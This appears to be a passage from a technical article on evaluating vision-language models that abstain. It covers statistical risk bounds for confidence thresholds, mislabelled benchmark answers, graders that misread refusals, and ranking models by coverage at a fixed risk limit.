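5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for log₂ m tries, rounded up.

The bound is the value of b that solves

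Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of tries), for j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true risk is b. With no errors and a single try, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which gives the figure of 299. Dividing δ by the number of tries allows for the chance that at least one of them looks good by luck. With 5,000 labelled questions there are 13 tries, so showing a risk below 1% with 95% confidence requires 554 answers without an error.

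Without this margin, a threshold can easily miss its target. Whitehead and colleagues chose thresholds for VisualBERT that gave 1% risk on one set of questions. On new questions from the same benchmark, the risk was 1.11% with the model's own probabilities and 1.22% with a trained selector. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) give this problem as their reason for using Geifman and El-Yaniv's method when identifying molecules from mass spectra.

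The guarantee does not require a good confidence score. A poor score leads to low coverage, or to a final bound above the target, so users should check the bound the method returns. But the labelled questions and the future ones must be independent draws from the same distribution, so the guarantee does not cover a user who starts sending different kinds of photographs. The guarantee applies to the average over all answers, and the risk can be higher for one type of question. It also requires each answer to be either right or wrong, so a benchmark with partial credit would first need a rule for what counts as an error.

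The published guarantees appear too strong. On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv report an error bound of 0.99% with a failure probability of 0.1%, based on about 31 errors in 3,900 accepted images. Their formula gives about 1.5% for those counts. For the ImageNet result with a 2% target and almost 60% coverage, it gives about 2.3%. The error rates on separate test images were all below the published bounds, so the thresholds worked in practice, but the counts do not support 99.9% confidence in those bounds.

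The proof also has a gap: it treats each threshold as fixed, even though the search uses the labelled questions to decide which one to try next. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies a guaranteed threshold to individual claims that vision-language models make about images. It avoids the gap by fixing a list of thresholds beforehand, dividing δ by the length of the list, and picking the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. With 100 thresholds on the list, showing a risk below 1% with 95% confidence requires 757 answers without an error.

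### When the reference answer is wrong

If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to have a risk of about 2%. If the questions with wrong reference answers are spread evenly through the model's confidence ranking, its C@1 will be close to zero, and it will have only a 0.2% chance of giving 299 answers without an apparent error.

Wrong labels are especially likely to look like confident errors, because a strong model can assign high confidence to a correct answer that the label contradicts. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured a related effect with 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of those where no classifier's answer matched the label. Ranking images by how little probability the classifiers gave to the label was almost as good at finding wrong labels.

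Whitehead and colleagues' manual check found fewer labelling problems. They set thresholds for a penalty of 100 per error and read every answer that earned no credit. Some of these answers were valid but missing from the reference list, or used different words for the same thing. Others were partly right, or differed from the reference only in being singular or plural. About 93% of the apparent errors were real, but the share was lower with the trained selectors:

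| Model | Real errors, own probabilities | Real errors, trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| ViLBERT | 97.8% | 88.1% |
| VisualBERT | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| CLIP-ViL | 94.7% | 87.2% |

One would expect this if a better selector removes real errors but not marking errors. The numbers are small, though, with only 47 apparent errors for CLIP-ViL with the selector. VQA v2 also has ten human answers per question, so its labels are probably more reliable than those of benchmarks with a single reference answer.

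Recent audits have found more problems elsewhere. For Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, two people relabelled the images behind POPE. Three of the other audits are less direct:

- Degtiarev and colleagues looked for MMStar questions on which three models chose the same option and the label disagreed.
- In DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 reviewed questions that all of 27 small models had answered incorrectly.
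- Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, used a language model to re-mark answers that official graders had rejected. In one example, the grader rejected "Air France" because the reference was "Airfrance".

| Benchmark | Finding | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 5.5% of labels wrong, 9% ambiguous | Two people |
| MMStar | 8.9% of labels suspect | Three models, no human check |
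| MMMU-Pro | 24.3% of questions discarded | GPT-5.2, with a deliberately strict rule |
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% of apparent errors acceptable | A language model, checked against people on a sample |

The items counted in the MMStar figure are candidates for human review. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is wrong. The MMMU-Pro figure includes ambiguous questions and images with too little detail, and the reviewing model may have rejected some valid specialist questions.

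Label errors can also change how models rank. On POPE's main score, averaged over its three variants, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 after the correction, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. In *SAFIRE* (2026), a fire and smoke benchmark, people found errors in 12.9% of 2,800 questions, but the models ranked in broadly the same order on the corrected set.

Organisers can improve a benchmark's low-risk results by rechecking only part of it. Example-VLM made 120 apparent errors on familiar questions above its threshold, few enough for people to read. Organisers should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because rechecking apparent errors alone can only lower the measured risk. They should then use any corrected labels to score every model.

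### Graders that misread abstentions

A grader has to distinguish a refusal from an answer. The original grader for JMMMU, a Japanese exam benchmark, picked an option at random when it could not find one in the reply. With four options, a quarter of a model's refusals would count as correct. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) counts such replies as incorrect instead, which removes the points gained by chance but still treats refusals as errors.

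A scoring program can also mistake answers for abstentions. GPT-5-nano answered about 10% of MMStar questions in ordinary prose, which a language model could read but Degtiarev and colleagues' letter-matching program could not. On HallusionBench, which has yes/no questions, the same program found no option letters and recorded every answer as an abstention.

A leaderboard should count answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately. Before using a grader, organisers could test it on replies that people have sorted into these groups and publish how often it misclassifies them. They should also keep the original replies. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program sometimes filled in a model's answer from the reference answer, and fixing this multiplied the number of suspect labels by eleven.

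### Measuring commercial models from outside

Many confidence scores need token probabilities or a model's internal state. Rodriguez and Rohrbach say that the companies' interfaces do not provide these for some leading models, citing an OpenAI forum post about the GPT-5 models and Anthropic's documentation. Organisers can still use several other methods:

| Method | Extra work per question | Main weakness |
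|---|---|---|
| Ask for a confidence number | Almost none | Many answers may share the highest value |
| Ask the question several times and measure agreement | Several runs of the model | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Ask several times whether the answer is true | Several short runs | Gives only a rough estimate of P(true) |
| Use a separate selector on the image, reasoning and answer | One run of another model | Needs labelled answers for training |
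| Allow "I don't know" under different stated penalties | One run per penalty | The model may respond to the wording instead of the penalty |

These methods are enough to calculate coverage and AUROC. Organisers can also send the model a question with a blank image to see whether its confidence falls.

Outside evaluators can't tell whether a poor result means that the model has no information about its errors or that the available confidence scores fail to capture it. To compare open and commercial models fairly, a leaderboard should test all of them with at least one confidence score that works for both. Developers could submit a second result using their own score, as long as they disclose its cost. Each entry should also give the test date and exact model version, since a company may change the model after the test.

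### If there has to be a single ranking

People will still want one list with a winner. AURC combines accuracy and ranking in a single number, but it averages over levels of coverage that a particular user may never choose. Zhou and colleagues also show that estimates of it from a finite test set are generally biased, although they approach the true value as the test grows. They describe an alternative called AUGRC, which counts the errors a system lets through as a share of all questions instead of only those it answers. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it follows directly from accuracy a and AUROC:

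AUGRC = (1 − a) · [a · (1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)/2].

A table with both columns therefore already contains it. Like AUROC, it hardly changes when one more confident error makes a 1% limit impossible to meet.

A more useful ranking would set a risk limit, such as 5%, and order models by their coverage with thresholds fixed in advance. Models whose upper bound on risk exceeded that limit would not qualify. Example-VLM would qualify on familiar questions, with 57% coverage and an upper bound of 4.9%, but not on shifted ones. With 5,000 test questions, models whose coverage differed by less than about two points should share a rank. Readers who tolerate more or less risk could sort the table by another limit, or by effective reliability with a penalty they choose.
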